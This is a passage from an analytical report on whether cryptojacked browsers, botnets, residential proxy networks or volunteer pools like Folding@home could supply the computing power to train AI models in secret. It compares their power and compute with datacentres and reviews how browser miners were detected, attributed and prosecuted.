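Even the generous estimate is small compared with the power use of a modern datacentre. 278,000 kilowatt-hours a day averages 11.6 megawatts. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the largest site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power and the next largest, Colossus 2, at 946. New Carlisle's chips could draw about 90 times as much power as all those browsers. The hash rate from the ledger, at the same assumed 32.5 watts per 50 hashes a second, implies that Coinhive's visitors used only 3.6 megawatts, which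 raises the ratio to about 290.

Both figures in this comparison are rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and IT power is what the computing hardware can draw, not what it draws at a given moment. The browser figure is based on an assumed wattage and covers only the processors.

Power is also a poor measure of AI work because laptops and accelerators do very different amounts of arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the H100 at 16-bit precision. *Apple vs. Oranges* (2025) reports measurements of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training, on four generations of Apple's chips for laptops and small desktops. The table applies each result to 11.6 megawatts.

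| Hardware and software | FLOP/s per watt | Speed of 11.6 megawatts' worth, in H100s at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Apple processor, ordinary code | Under 1 billion | Under 12 |
| Apple processor, Apple's optimised library | 200–270 billion | 2,300–3,200 |
| Apple graphics unit, Apple's optimised library | 210–460 billion | 2,500–5,400 |
| H100 | Up to 1.4 trillion | 16,400 |

The whole population of mining browsers has the computing power of fewer than a dozen H100s with ordinary code, or a few thousand with the best software for the processor. In theory, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 27 years in the first case and 37 to 50 days in the second.

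The second figure is unreliable because it assumes that every machine spends all its time on arithmetic and none on synchronisation, and that a web page can use the chip as well as Apple's own software does. It also assumes that visitors in 2018 had better computers than they did, since none of the Apple chips existed yet. The gap between the two results does show that a raw count of hijacked machines, or of their watts, is almost no guide to how much computing they could do.

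The comparison also leaves out the Intel and AMD processors that most of Coinhive's visitors used, and the powerful graphics cards in gaming PCs. The H100's figure is a theoretical peak while Apple's are measurements, so the real gap is probably narrower than the table shows. Newer accelerators widen it again, and Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading AI hardware rises by about 40% a year.

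Recent laptops also contain a separate unit for running AI models. In the most favourable test, *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt on Apple's M1 chip and 2.3 trillion on the M5, both better than the H100's rating. But the unit draws less than 10 watts, so even at its best on the M1 it has no more than about a fiftieth of an H100's speed. Efficiency per watt may soon stop being the main objection to using home computers, but each one would still have little computing power, and the connections between them would still be slow.

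Hijacked computing in general may have drawn more than 11.6 megawatts, because Hong and colleagues looked only at web pages, and mostly popular ones. Rüth and colleagues mention botnets that mined Monero on millions of infected machines, where the software remains after the owner closes the browser.

### Whether visitors would have agreed

In October 2017 Coinhive released AuthedMine, a version of its miner that asked users for permission before it ran. How much it was used bears on whether Coinhive depended on secrecy or whether people would willingly lend their processors to avoid advertisements. Coinhive told KrebsOnSecurity that AuthedMine accounted for about 35% of the mining on its platform. The security company Malwarebytes put the share at little more than 1%, based on how often its software blocked each version. The first figure measures mining and the second measures blocked connections,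 so they could both be right, but such a wide gap is hard to explain. Coinhive blamed antivirus companies for blocking AuthedMine along with the version that didn't ask permission.

In spring 2018, Venskutonis and colleagues built a blog that 107 volunteers could read only after choosing either advertisements or mining. Only 23 (21.5%) chose mining. Those who chose advertisements mostly worried that mining would slow down their device or preferred what they knew. Only four people chose mining on phones, and none of the self-described cryptocurrency experts did.

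The study's better-known result, that more than 60% would choose mining, comes from a conditional question. The researchers asked the 84 people who had chosen advertisements whether they would switch next time if they could keep half of the coins, and 51 said yes. These were stated intentions about a hypothetical payment, from a small sample recruited online. The result suggests that people are open to renting out their processors, but it does not show that they prefer mining to advertising.

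Mining also left websites with little to share, since advertisements would have earned them 46 times as much. For mining to match that, the average visitor would have had to stay for nearly two hours instead of two and a half minutes, or own a computer more than 40 times as fast. The median visit was six times as long for visitors who mined as for the advertising group, but the miners had chosen mining and may have stayed because they were curious to watch it work.

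The law is unsettled on whether a website must ask visitors before using their computers to mine. In the 2015 Tidbit settlement, New Jersey's attorney general insisted on notice and a chance to refuse. The Supreme Court of Japan took a more lenient view in its *Judgment concerning a method of determining whether a program code falls under …* (2022). The case concerned a man who ran a website about music made with voice-synthesis software. He signed up with Coinhive a week after its launch and set the miner to use about half of each visitor's processor, without telling visitors or asking their permission. Prosecutors charged him with storing a program that gives "unauthorised commands" to other people's computers.

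The trial court acquitted him, but in February 2020 the Tokyo High Court convicted him and fined him 100,000 yen. It reasoned that the program used visitors' machines for someone else's profit, gave the visitors nothing, and left them no way to find out or refuse. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction on 20 January 2022.

Under the Japanese statute, a program is criminal only if it acts against the user's intention and is socially unacceptable. The Supreme Court agreed with the High Court on intention, since ordinary users in 2017 did not know that a website might mine on their computers. But it sided with the defendant on acceptability, because the miner ran only while the page was open and slowed the computer too little for the visitor to notice. The court also reasoned that the miner's effects were much like those of advertising programs, which run without prior consent, and that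 websites need some way to earn money.

The lawyer Takanori Abe reports in *Japan Supreme Court acquits defendant in Coinhive case* that all five justices agreed on the acquittal. The prosecutors had warned that an acquittal would make Japan a target for people worldwide who wanted free processing power. The defence replied that a conviction would make it hard to distinguish mining from everyday tools such as Google Analytics, and that running code on one's own website was nothing like breaking into somebody else's.

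The ruling therefore does not help intruders like those who altered Browsealoud. For website owners, it makes the outcome depend heavily on how much of the visitor's computing power the program uses. Abe notes that some commentators expect a different outcome for a miner that takes up much more of the processor and memory. AI training in a browser would be valuable to its operator only if it used that much, so someone whose page trained a model on visitors' computers would have a much weaker defence than the man with the music website.

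## Finding browser miners, from the 2018 block lists to the 2025 campaign

The Japanese website owner set his miner to use so little processing power that visitors didn't notice it, and many others did the same. This left defenders with little to look for, since a browser miner also steals no files, doesn't break into the visitor's computer, and uses functions that browsers offer to every page. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 42 research papers on cryptojacking, explains that security software looks for harmful behaviour, so it tends to treat a miner as an ordinary program that uses a lot of processing power.

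Researchers therefore searched for the websites rather than the victims. They had automated browsers visit sites and record what each page made the browser do. In *MineSweeper*, Konoth, Vineti and colleagues (2018) crawled 991,513 of the most popular sites in one week of March 2018 and found 1,735 that mined without asking, or about 1 in 570. In *Thieves in the Browser*, the conference version of *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild*, Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2019) found 1,939 active miners among the top million sites, or about 1 in 500. Including sites that carried the same code but weren't mining at the time raised the total to 2,506.

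The two totals are close, but the crawls covered different things, and both totals are best read as minimums. Musch and colleagues opened only home pages. Konoth and colleagues also opened three inner pages on each site, and 744 of their 1,735 sites mined only there. Most of those were video sites that began mining when the visitor clicked on a film. But Konoth's crawler left each page after four seconds, so it would have missed any miner that started later.

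Konoth and colleagues found a notice about mining on only 67 of the 1,735 sites, and 51 of those 67 were proxies for The Pirate Bay.

Neither team found that browser mining made much money. The ten most profitable sites in the crawl by Musch and colleagues earned an estimated $119 to $340 a day each. In the other crawl, the average site earned $111 a month, and more than half earned less than $10. Together, the sites in that crawl made about $189,000 a month, or 25 Monero a day at the price the researchers used. That is roughly half of what the ledger shows for Coinhive alone, so estimates based on website traffic can be too low as well as too high.

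### Known addresses and code

A block list contains web addresses and fragments of code already linked to mining. The browser or an extension checks each page against the list and blocks anything that matches. This takes little computation and stops the miner before it runs.

Musch and colleagues checked three popular block lists against their 2,506 sites. MinerBlock's list matched 1,402 (56%), No Coin's matched 1,039 (41%), and a related list for ad blockers matched 1,049 (42%). No Coin had more than 560,000 users at the time, even though its list missed over half the miners. Konoth and colleagues got a worse result when they revisited their own sites on 9 May 2018. A tool using an up-to-date block list found 272 sites still mining, while their own detector found those 272 and another 513.

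The lists worked well against standard code from Coinhive and its main imitators but missed altered versions. They also depended on volunteers, who needed time to react, and Hong and colleagues had already shown that many mining domains disappeared before an update arrived. Broader rules would catch more miners but also block harmless files.

Nobody measured a proper false-alarm rate for these lists. MinerBlock flagged 197 sites that Musch and colleagues had not identified as miners. They checked a sample of such disagreements and found that some came from overly broad rules, but the main cause was inactive miners, such as old copies of Coinhive's script that had stopped working when Coinhive changed its system. Block lists flag these scripts because they match known mining code without checking whether it still works.

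A block list also can't catch a script that nobody has seen before. Lists could catch miners because thousands of sites reused the same few scripts for months. Someone who trained one model on hijacked browsers might use a script only once.

### Processor load

A page that nobody is using should leave the processor almost idle, but a miner keeps it busy. Musch and colleagues used this difference to find miners. Their crawler monitored each home page for five seconds and flagged 4,627 sites that showed some sign of heavy computation. It then monitored those sites for 30 seconds each, and the researchers confirmed a miner if a single function in the page's code took up at least 10% of the available processor time. The busiest function on a typical site averaged 0.2%, far below that threshold. In a trial, the method detected mining on all 24 test pages, which ran two common miners at various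 speeds.

They did not publish a false-alarm rate for the method. They checked it by sorting the JavaScript from the confirmed sites into 23 groups and inspecting one example from each. All 23 were miners. Tekiner and colleagues list measured error rates for two detectors that combine processor load with other signs of activity in the browser. Outguard, tested on sites from the top million, detected 97.9% of miners and raised false alarms on 1.1% of harmless pages. CoinPolice, tested on 47,000 samples, detected 97.8% of miners, with a false-alarm rate of 0.74%.

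High processor use on its own is a poor sign of mining because online games and video also work the processor hard. Miners also lowered their processor use. Konoth and colleagues found at least 197 mining sites that used less than half of the processor, so an alarm set at 50% would have missed 11.36% of the total. Only 12 sites used less than a quarter. Musch and colleagues found that sites most commonly used 50–70% of the processor, and that about 5% of sites started more mining threads than the processor could run at once. They also found that the two miners they tested never used less than about 20% of the processor, however low the setting.

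A miner that limits itself to a quarter of the processor makes about a quarter of the guesses, so its operator needs four times as many visitors to earn the same amount. The same limit would also slow anyone training a model on hijacked devices, probably by more, because machines that must synchronise spend time waiting for the slowest.

### What the running code does

Some detectors look for the mining calculation itself. Nearly all browser miners used WebAssembly, a compact code format that lets a web page run almost as fast as an installed program. Musch and colleagues found that the ordinary JavaScript that started the miners varied widely, but almost all the WebAssembly that did the hashing came from Coinhive's original.

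Konoth and colleagues designed MineSweeper to recognise that engine. CryptoNight, Monero's hash function at the time, combines five standard cryptographic functions and can't produce a valid hash if any of them is missing. Each function repeats a characteristic mix of simple bit operations. MineSweeper counts these operations in every part of a page's WebAssembly and compares the counts with a profile of each function. In the researchers' example, a profile contains 80 "exclusive or" operations, 85 left shifts and 32 right shifts, so code with counts of 86, 85 and 33 is a close match. They chose this evidence because it is hard to remove without slowing the miner.

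A repeat crawl of the top million sites in April 2018, done to test MineSweeper, collected 748 pieces of WebAssembly, of which 40 were distinct. Thirty-six were miners and four were harmless: a magazine reader, a video player, an arithmetic library and a hyphenation tool. MineSweeper identified all 36 miners and raised no false alarms.

The detection result is impressive because three of the miners came from services the researchers had not used to build the profiles. The false-alarm result is very weak evidence, since a detector that wrongly flagged half of all harmless programs would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing that test. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that too few sites used WebAssembly for anything other than mining for them to assemble a larger sample.

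MineSweeper also measures how a program uses the processor's cache. Because CryptoNight uses memory heavily, miners read from the fastest cache about 15 times as often as browser games did. On another computer, a miner limited to 20% of the processor still made about 14 times as many of these reads as a game, so lowering the load did not hide it. But one of the measurements that worked on the first computer was useless on the second. Reading the processor counters that supply these measurements also requires administrator rights, so the operating system would have to provide this protection.

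The main weakness of this approach is that it recognises only the calculation it was built for. Monero has since moved to a different algorithm, RandomX, so the CryptoNight profiles would need replacing. They also would not detect AI training, which consists mostly of matrix multiplication. A detector for training would need its own profile and would have to distinguish training from legitimate AI features that run in the browser.

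### Network traffic

A company can monitor traffic where its network meets the internet, without installing anything on employees' computers. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector for this purpose, called Crypto-Aegis. It examines the size of each data packet and the time between packets rather than the contents, which are usually encrypted.

Crypto-Aegis was tested on recorded traffic from Bitcoin, Monero and Bytecoin software, mixed with traffic from Microsoft Office, Skype and YouTube. On incoming traffic, it recognised 290,728 of 298,707 cryptocurrency events (97.3%) and wrongly flagged 10,255 of an equal number of ordinary events (3.4%). Results for outgoing traffic were similar.

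Those numbers come from a handful of recordings and only three ordinary applications, far fewer than a real office runs. The test also used installed cryptocurrency programs, including some that keep a full copy of the ledger, rather than miners in browser tabs. Miners were harder to recognise than the ledger-keeping programs because they send so little data. On some encrypted connections, Crypto-Aegis matched only 77% of mining traffic to the right program, though most of its errors confused one cryptocurrency with another.

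Incoming Monero packets in these recordings were typically 131 bytes and arrived about 14 seconds apart, which is hard to reconcile with Tekiner and colleagues' description of mining traffic as "massive". Since Crypto-Aegis needs five packets to reach a decision, it would take about 70 seconds to detect this miner. The average visitor to one of Eskandari and colleagues' parked domains would have left long before that. Training would generate far more traffic than mining, so a network monitor would have much more to detect.

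Network evidence also comes from the domain name system, the directory browsers use to find a website's numerical address. Its records cover many users at once. Sachan, Agarwal and Shukla (2022), in *DNS based In-Browser Cryptojacking Detection*, analysed about 335 million lookups from January 2020, which included 1,188 known cryptojacking domains. Their best method found only 59.5% of these domains, little better than the best block list. The records show when people looked up a site and where it was hosted, but little about what the page did once it opened.

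| Evidence | Detector | Tested on | Miners detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known addresses and code | MinerBlock's list | 2,506 mining sites | 56% | Not measured |
| Processor load and other browser activity | Outguard | Sites from the top million | 97.9% | 1.1% |
| Processor load and other browser activity | CoinPolice | 47,000 samples | 97.8% | 0.74% |
| Character of the code | MineSweeper | 36 miners, 4 harmless programs | 100% | 0 of 4 |
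| Network traffic | Crypto-Aegis | 597,414 incoming traffic events | 97.3% | 3.4% |

The tests differ too much to rank the detectors. Tekiner and colleagues complain that many studies don't say whether the detector works while the user is browsing, or give the dates of their samples, even though mining sites change quickly. The studies also don't measure how much the detector slows the user's computer, which matters because it is meant to run all day.

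Because miners were rare, even the low false-alarm rates can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 1 site in 500 runs a miner, a detector with Outguard's error rates would find nearly all of the 2,000 mining sites in a million, but would also wrongly flag about 11,000 others.

### Who was behind the miners

Finding a miner did not reveal who was collecting the money. Only Coinhive or a similar service could match the key in a page to a wallet, and one account could have several keys. Investigators couldn't trace the payments either, because Monero's ledger hides the recipients. Of the 1,735 sites that Konoth and colleagues found, only six exposed a wallet address.

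The keys did show which sites belonged together. Konoth and colleagues found 11 groups of sites that shared both a key and a server. They found nine more by looking for sites that connected to the same server and checking by hand that the miner was installed the same way on each. These 20 groups, which they called campaigns, included 566 sites, about a third of the total.

The largest campaign covered 139 sites that all embedded a video player from the same company. It earned an estimated $31,000 a month, nearly two-thirds of the income of all 20 campaigns. The researchers estimated that this player and those of seven similar services appeared on about 2,500 streaming sites with more than 250 million viewers a month. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking Campaign Impacts Nearly 1,500 Websites* describes another case, in which a researcher traced mining code on hundreds of sites to one altered file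 in a customer-service chat widget.

Musch and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a few keys appearing on 40 to 55 sites each. They also found 23 pages with more than one key, which connected groups that had looked separate. Sachan and colleagues list a larger search that identified 204 campaigns.

Many separate operators, rather than a few gangs, ran browser miners. Hong and colleagues found evidence of this, and two-thirds of the 1,735 sites in the *MineSweeper* study had no visible connection to any other. But even the independent operators mostly relied on shared services. The *MineSweeper* sites used 28 mining services and 159 servers between them. Tekiner and colleagues collected 6,269 domains with mining scripts in their code and found that 85% used one of 14 known services.

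Individual visitors' devices were therefore hard to see, but the servers coordinating them were few and fairly easy to find. The researchers could identify these servers without access to any victim's computer, because anyone who opened an infected page could see which server it contacted. A hijacked training pool's coordinating server would be exposed in the same way.

Finding the server doesn't identify its operator. A shared key shows that one account is behind 139 sites, but not who owns the account or which country they live in. To interrupt a campaign, the authorities may need only the cooperation of a hosting company or mining pool. One campaign on hacked sites used a public pool, which had already blacklisted the campaign's wallet when Konoth and colleagues looked it up. But the authorities would need the operator's name to fine them for failing to report a model.

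### How long browser mining lasted

Many miners were short-lived even while Coinhive was operating. When Konoth and colleagues returned to their 1,735 sites after about eight weeks, MineSweeper found 785 still mining. It may have missed a few, but most of the other 950 had probably stopped.

Coinhive's closure in March 2019 had a much greater effect. Browser mining continued with other suppliers, but on a much smaller scale. Varlioglu, Gonen and colleagues rechecked the 2,770 sites that Hong and colleagues had identified and found only 24 still mining (*Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, 2020). Those 24 sites used eight scripts, which they traced to 632 sites in all.

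They also found that more than 7,000 sites still contained Coinhive's code in September 2019, six months after Coinhive shut down, when the code could no longer earn anyone money. A researcher who counted scripts without running them could easily have concluded that mining was thriving. The same caution applies to the 6,269 domains that Tekiner and colleagues found by searching the source code of web pages.

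Some criminals found better uses for hacked websites than mining. Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* reported a lack of new mining campaigns against vulnerable sites, after waves of them a year earlier. Intruders were now using hacked online shops to steal customers' card details and other hacked sites to spread fake software updates. Mining also declined on hacked internet routers. In August 2018, according to Musch and colleagues, intruders were using more than 200,000 routers to insert a miner into the web pages that passed through them. After Coinhive closed, Malwarebytes found far fewer routers running a miner, though several hundred carried a newer one alongside the defunct Coinhive code.

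Others moved their mining to cloud servers, and Tekiner and colleagues report that such attacks became popular after the closure. Cloud servers give attackers a reliable connection and far more computing power than a laptop, and a miner can run on them for much longer than a visitor stays on a page. This counts against the argument from cryptojacking, because criminals who wanted more computing power moved towards datacentres, where AI developers already are.

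Between October and December 2021, Sachan and colleagues searched the code of Indian government websites for 66 known miner signatures and found none. Intruders had previously planted miners on government sites in India. Because the search relied on known code, it could have missed altered miners, as block lists did.

Browser mining then made a limited return after a period of decline. In July 2025, *CryptoJacking is dead*, by the web security company cside, reported a miner on more than 3,500 websites. The miner kept its processor use low to avoid attention. According to The Hacker News, nobody knew how the intruders had broken into the sites, but the domain that supplied the miner had earlier supplied code for stealing card details. The operators apparently treated mining as another way to make money from sites they could already alter.

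This campaign was as centralised as those of 2018. cside traced the miner on all those sites to one script, which came from one domain and connected to one server. Investigators could start from that script, whereas finding the affected visitors one by one would have been very difficult.

As with Coinhive, the number of sites is a poor guide to the campaign's computing power. In 2018, 3,500 sites would have earned about $390,000 a month at the average income in Konoth and colleagues' crawl, but only about 80 cents a month at the rate of Eskandari and colleagues' parked domains. The 2025 campaign's figure is presumably somewhere in between.

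It is unclear how common browser mining is in 2026. The two crawls of the top million sites date from 2018, and no comparable figure for 2026 is readily available, though one may exist. The 2025 campaign shows that someone could still put a miner on thousands of websites eight years after Coinhive opened. It does not show how many other campaigns were running, or whether any device mined for longer than a single visit.

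## Browser botnets and what their operators used them for

Operators of browser botnets can choose how to use the browsers they control, and their choices are evidence of what those browsers are worth. Some have mined cryptocurrency. Most of the others have used the devices' internet connections or stolen from the devices' owners.

### Two research demonstrations

At the Black Hat security conference in 2013, Jeremiah Grossman and Matt Johansen of WhiteHat Security showed in *Million Browser Botnet* that anyone could recruit browsers by buying advertisements. They paid about 50 cents per thousand showings, so a million browsers would have cost around $500. Browsers that displayed the ad ran their code and overloaded a server they owned with requests. They listed other possible uses, including spam and password cracking.

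Operators lost control of a browser when the user left the page. This hardly matters for flooding a website with requests, but it makes computation expensive. At Coinhive's 2018 rates, an ad that cost a twentieth of a cent would have had to mine for about eight minutes to earn back its cost.

Grossman and Johansen pointed out that no patch existed, because the browsers were working as designed. But in May 2020 Google announced, citing mining ads as one reason, that Chrome would unload any ad the user had not interacted with once the ad had used 4 megabytes of network data, 15 seconds of processor time within half a minute, or 60 seconds of processor time in total. A million ads that each used the full 60 seconds would together supply less than two years of one browser's processor time. The data limit would be an even greater obstacle to training. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 1.2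 billion parameters takes up 2.4 gigabytes, which is 600 times what one ad may transfer.

In *Master of Web Puppets*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019, Papadopoulos, Ilia and colleagues described a prototype that kept a browser working for a remote operator after the user had closed the page. It worked in all the major browsers and needed no installation. They suggested using it for mining, password cracking and flooding websites.

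The prototype still worked only while the browser was running, and the researchers built it to warn browser makers, not to recruit the public's browsers. Ordinary websites rely on background code for features such as notifications, so browser makers have kept it but limited how long it can run. Chrome shuts the code down soon after it becomes idle and stops any task that runs for more than a few minutes.

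The two computing jobs in these demonstrations, mining and password cracking, both consist of independent guesses. Neither demonstration included a job that required the browsers to keep exchanging results, as AI training would.

### Mellowtel and the market for web pages

Mellowtel is a code library that developers add to their browser extensions to earn money. It waits until the user is inactive, loads a web page out of sight and sends the contents to a server. In July 2025 the security company Secure Annex reported finding it in 245 extensions. *Browser extensions hijacked for web scraping botnet* (Cimpanu, 2025) put the number of users at more than a million, and TechRadar's *Nearly a million browsers affected by more malicious browser extensions* put it just below that. Both figures count installations, and the number of browsers that fetched pages would be lower, since Mellowtel says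 it sends no work to users who have not opted in.

Mellowtel's customers were AI companies. Mellowtel tells users that their connections help "AI labs & startups train their models" by requesting public websites. *Responding to ArsTechnica (Condé Naste) and 'Mellow-Drama' Articles*, by the library's author, Ali, describes the customers as young, venture-backed AI companies in San Francisco and New York that bought access through a web-scraping service called Olostep. It also mentions AI products that look things up on the web while answering a question, so only part of the demand came from training. Extension developers received 55% of the revenue.

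Ali rejects the term "botnet" for these browsers because users are supposed to agree first. But he accepts Secure Annex's criticism that nothing stopped a developer from opting in every user automatically. In *The Road Ahead*, he acknowledges that browser stores removed some of the extensions as malware for not asking for consent. Mellowtel now reviews each extension before sending it any work. The pool therefore included both lent and hijacked devices, and nobody has published the proportions.

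A browser extension is a much better base for computation than a web page because it stays installed for months, and Mellowtel's already waited for the computer to be idle. Mellowtel had a million browsers, while 58,000 to 292,000 mining around the clock would have matched Coinhive's output. Yet it sold the browsers' internet connections and left their processors almost unused. It sent no requests to browsers on slow or mobile connections, even though fetching a web page takes far less data than synchronising a model.

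The browsers' use could have changed. Cimpanu reports that John Tuckner, the founder of Secure Annex, warned that nobody outside the company behind the library could know whom it would sell to next or what the library might do then. Once an operator can send work to a million browsers, the people who own those browsers have little control over what the work is.

### IPIDEA and the rented home connection

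The same business is far larger outside the browser. A residential proxy network relays its customers' internet traffic through other people's homes, so the traffic appears to come from a household's address instead of the customer's. IPIDEA, a Chinese company, ran one of the largest. It paid app developers, typically per download, to include software that turned users' phones and Windows computers into relays.

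In late January 2026 Google took legal action against IPIDEA's web domains, shared technical information with other companies and set Android's built-in protection to remove apps that contained the code. Google's *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026) gives the number of devices only as "millions". CyberScoop's *Google's disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* reports more exact figures from Lumen, a telecoms company that helped with the action. Lumen had been seeing about 8.5 million proxies a day connect to IPIDEA's servers and believed the true number was 10 to 11 million. Just after the action it saw about 5 million.

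Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites*, a 2026 study of the proxy business, found that IPIDEA had recovered and passed its old size by early July, at close to ten million addresses a day. Operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors until they have rebuilt their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that Google saw this after it acted against IPIDEA and expected it again when it moved against another network, NetNut, in July.

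This is better evidence than anything from browser mining that hidden use of home devices can persist, but it is weaker evidence about computing power, partly because the counts are so unreliable.

| Network | Larger figure | Smaller figure |
|---|---|---|
| ASOCKS | 17 million addresses, according to Dutch police | 100,000–200,000 victims, measured by Lumen |
| IPIDEA | More than 100 million addresses, advertised by the company | 8.5 million a day before Google's action, measured by Lumen |
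| NetNut | At least 2 million devices, estimated by Google | Nearly 1.5 million addresses a day, measured by Lumen |

Home internet addresses change, so one device can appear as several over a few weeks. Several devices in one home can also share an address. Networks resell each other's devices, and Lumen often finds more than one network's software on the same machine, so adding up the networks' sizes would count many devices more than once.

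Many of the devices also have little processing power to spare. NetNut's software, for example, ran on smart TVs and streaming boxes, which make good relays because they are always on and connected.

### Who rented the connections

Criminals and spies used these networks heavily. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses. Some used them to break into companies' cloud accounts or to try common passwords on many accounts at once. In one week of June, Google saw 316 such groups using addresses it suspected belonged to NetNut. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that NetNut's customers mostly used it for mass copying of web content, advertising fraud and taking over accounts.

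IPIDEA denied running a botnet. In iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*, the company said that apps must tell users what the software does, that it checks customers' identities, and that any open network can be abused. It admitted that some of its resellers did not check identities properly.

The uses IPIDEA advertised included AI data collection, price monitoring and market research, but this doesn't prove that any AI company bought the service. Lumen reports seeing AI companies use residential proxies to gather training text from around the world and get round websites' rules, but it doesn't name the companies or the networks. *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node in the AIScraping* (buchodi, 2026) describes the same trade at Bright Data, which advertises more than 400 million home IP addresses and obtains them through apps that ask for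 consent.

AI companies pay for home connections because, as buchodi explains, many websites now block requests from datacentres. A datacentre can't supply a household IP address, but AI companies can already rent faster processors there than household devices have. This seems the most likely reason why the AI industry has paid to use the internet connections of borrowed devices but not their processors.

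Device owners who are asked for consent may not understand what they are agreeing to. Corrons and Rubín (2026), in *Your IP, Their Traffic*, found that 17.2% of the Americans they surveyed used an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth, but only 8.8% of respondents could correctly say how residential proxies work. After reading an explanation, 76.5% said they would be concerned. Someone who wanted to use people's processors instead of their internet connections might therefore not need to hide it. They could describe the arrangement vaguely and rely on most people to accept it.

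At least one group took over a pool of this kind for another purpose, flooding websites with traffic. The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of about 2 million Android devices, got into home devices through proxy networks, including IPIDEA's, without renting access. They could have run any other program within the devices' limits.

### The Optimizely incident

On 16 November 2026 an attacker reached visitors to some of the world's busiest websites by adding malicious code to files delivered by Optimizely, whose tool companies use to test and personalise their web pages. Helme (2026), in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely*, traced the code to the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN, Zoom and HSBC. EconoTimes' *Optimizely Flaw Put Malicious Code on Sites Linked to 178 Organizations* (2026) reports that he checked 1,611 of the files and found 188 infected.

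The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own to divert payments. It also copied card details, took cookies and screenshots, and tried to break into iPhones and iPads. Greig (2026), in *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites*, reports that Optimizely confirmed the incident that evening and said it had removed the code and blocked the route the attacker used.

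Helme first saw the code on the BBC's site at 04:21 UTC. By 21:52 only one infected file was left, so the attacker had access to this large audience for less than a day. That is long enough to steal card numbers, but training even the small 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example would have taken a thousand H100s more than a day and a half.

The attacker had code running in the browsers of people visiting 178 organisations' sites, and used it to go after payments, accounts and phones rather than for computation. The known takings do not prove that theft paid better. Helme's company traced at least $7,000 in stolen cryptocurrency. If all 178 organisations' sites had mined as profitably as the ten best mining sites of 2018, at $119 to $340 a day each, they would have earned between $21,000 and $61,000 in a day. The stolen cards may have been worth much more than the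 cryptocurrency, but Greig quotes Helme saying that he cannot see how many there were.

### Whether anyone would have noticed hidden training

These operators took internet connections, IP addresses and money. Some of the connections helped AI companies gather training data. None of the reports describes anyone training a model on the devices themselves, although a well-hidden training run would not appear in any report.

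For the cases above, the objection is fairly weak. Mellowtel had published its source code, and Tuckner read it. Helme examined the code the attacker added to Optimizely's files. Google and Lumen studied the software and servers behind the proxy networks. Training would have needed its own program on each device and a steady exchange of data with a coordinator, and people looking for abuse would have had good reason to report either.

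The case that a training run could go unnoticed is stronger for pools that nobody has examined. Investigators often begin with a complaint, such as a stolen card or a flooded website, and a training run would produce few of those. But miners also produced few complaints, and researchers still found thousands of them. Lumen's method doesn't depend on complaints either. It looks for groups of devices that start contacting the same server, which devices training a model would also do unless their operator had found another way to coordinate them.

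Even so, noticing a group of devices is easier than establishing what all of them are doing. Lumen tracks more than 30 malicious proxy botnets. If researchers had checked every one and found no training, and if these were a random sample of all botnets, the 95% upper limit on the share of botnets training models would still be about one in ten, by the standard rule of dividing three by the number of cases. The real sample is worse than a random one because Lumen selected proxy networks, whose operators sell connections.

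Operators' choices also depend on what customers will pay for. Chinese operators run about half of the botnets Lumen tracks, and Lumen describes them as selling proxies. US export controls restrict China's supply of accelerators, so one might expect somebody there to have tried home devices for training if they were an attractive substitute. But a government or developer that could not buy accelerators would not be weighing training against proxy sales, and might accept a very inefficient pool of devices if it had no alternative.

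## Folding@home: the largest pool of lent computers

The proxy networks reach millions of devices but sell hardly any of the devices' computing power. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold and move. It is a better guide to how much computing consumer devices can supply, because volunteers lend it their processors and it has published running totals for years.

*Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), an account by the project's founders, describes its launch in October 2000, when they offered the public a screen saver containing their simulation software. In about a year, more than 40,000 people contributed 10,000 processor-years of work. PlayStation 3 owners joined later, and in September 2007 the project became the first computing system of any kind to sustain a petaFLOP/s.

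### Why protein simulation divides so well

A protein simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats. When Folding@home launched, one processor needed about a day to simulate a nanosecond of movement, so a few microseconds would have taken years. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a thousand computers connected over the internet can't do much to speed up a single simulation.

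Folding@home gets around this by running many short simulations from different starting shapes. Researchers then combine the results into a map of the shapes a protein can take and how likely it is to move between them. They can reconstruct a rare movement from thousands of short simulations that each covered part of it.

Each volunteer's computer receives one of these short simulations, called a work unit. According to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021), the computer contacts the project's servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit. In between, it works alone for tens of minutes to a few days. If the owner switches it off for good, the project loses only that work unit.

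Training a model is more like running one very long simulation, because each update starts from the result of the last. Thousands of briefly trained models don't combine into one well-trained model the way short simulations combine into a map.

Some of Folding@home's own research also needed results back before the next step could start. To choose starting shapes for the coronavirus spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues ran 22 simulations at a time, ranked the results, and began the next round from the most promising ones. They ran these rounds on Microsoft's cloud and gave volunteers the large batch of independent simulations that followed. They don't explain the choice, but a round can't finish before its slowest simulation, so a volunteer who took three days to return one would delay the next round.

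### The pandemic and the two peak figures

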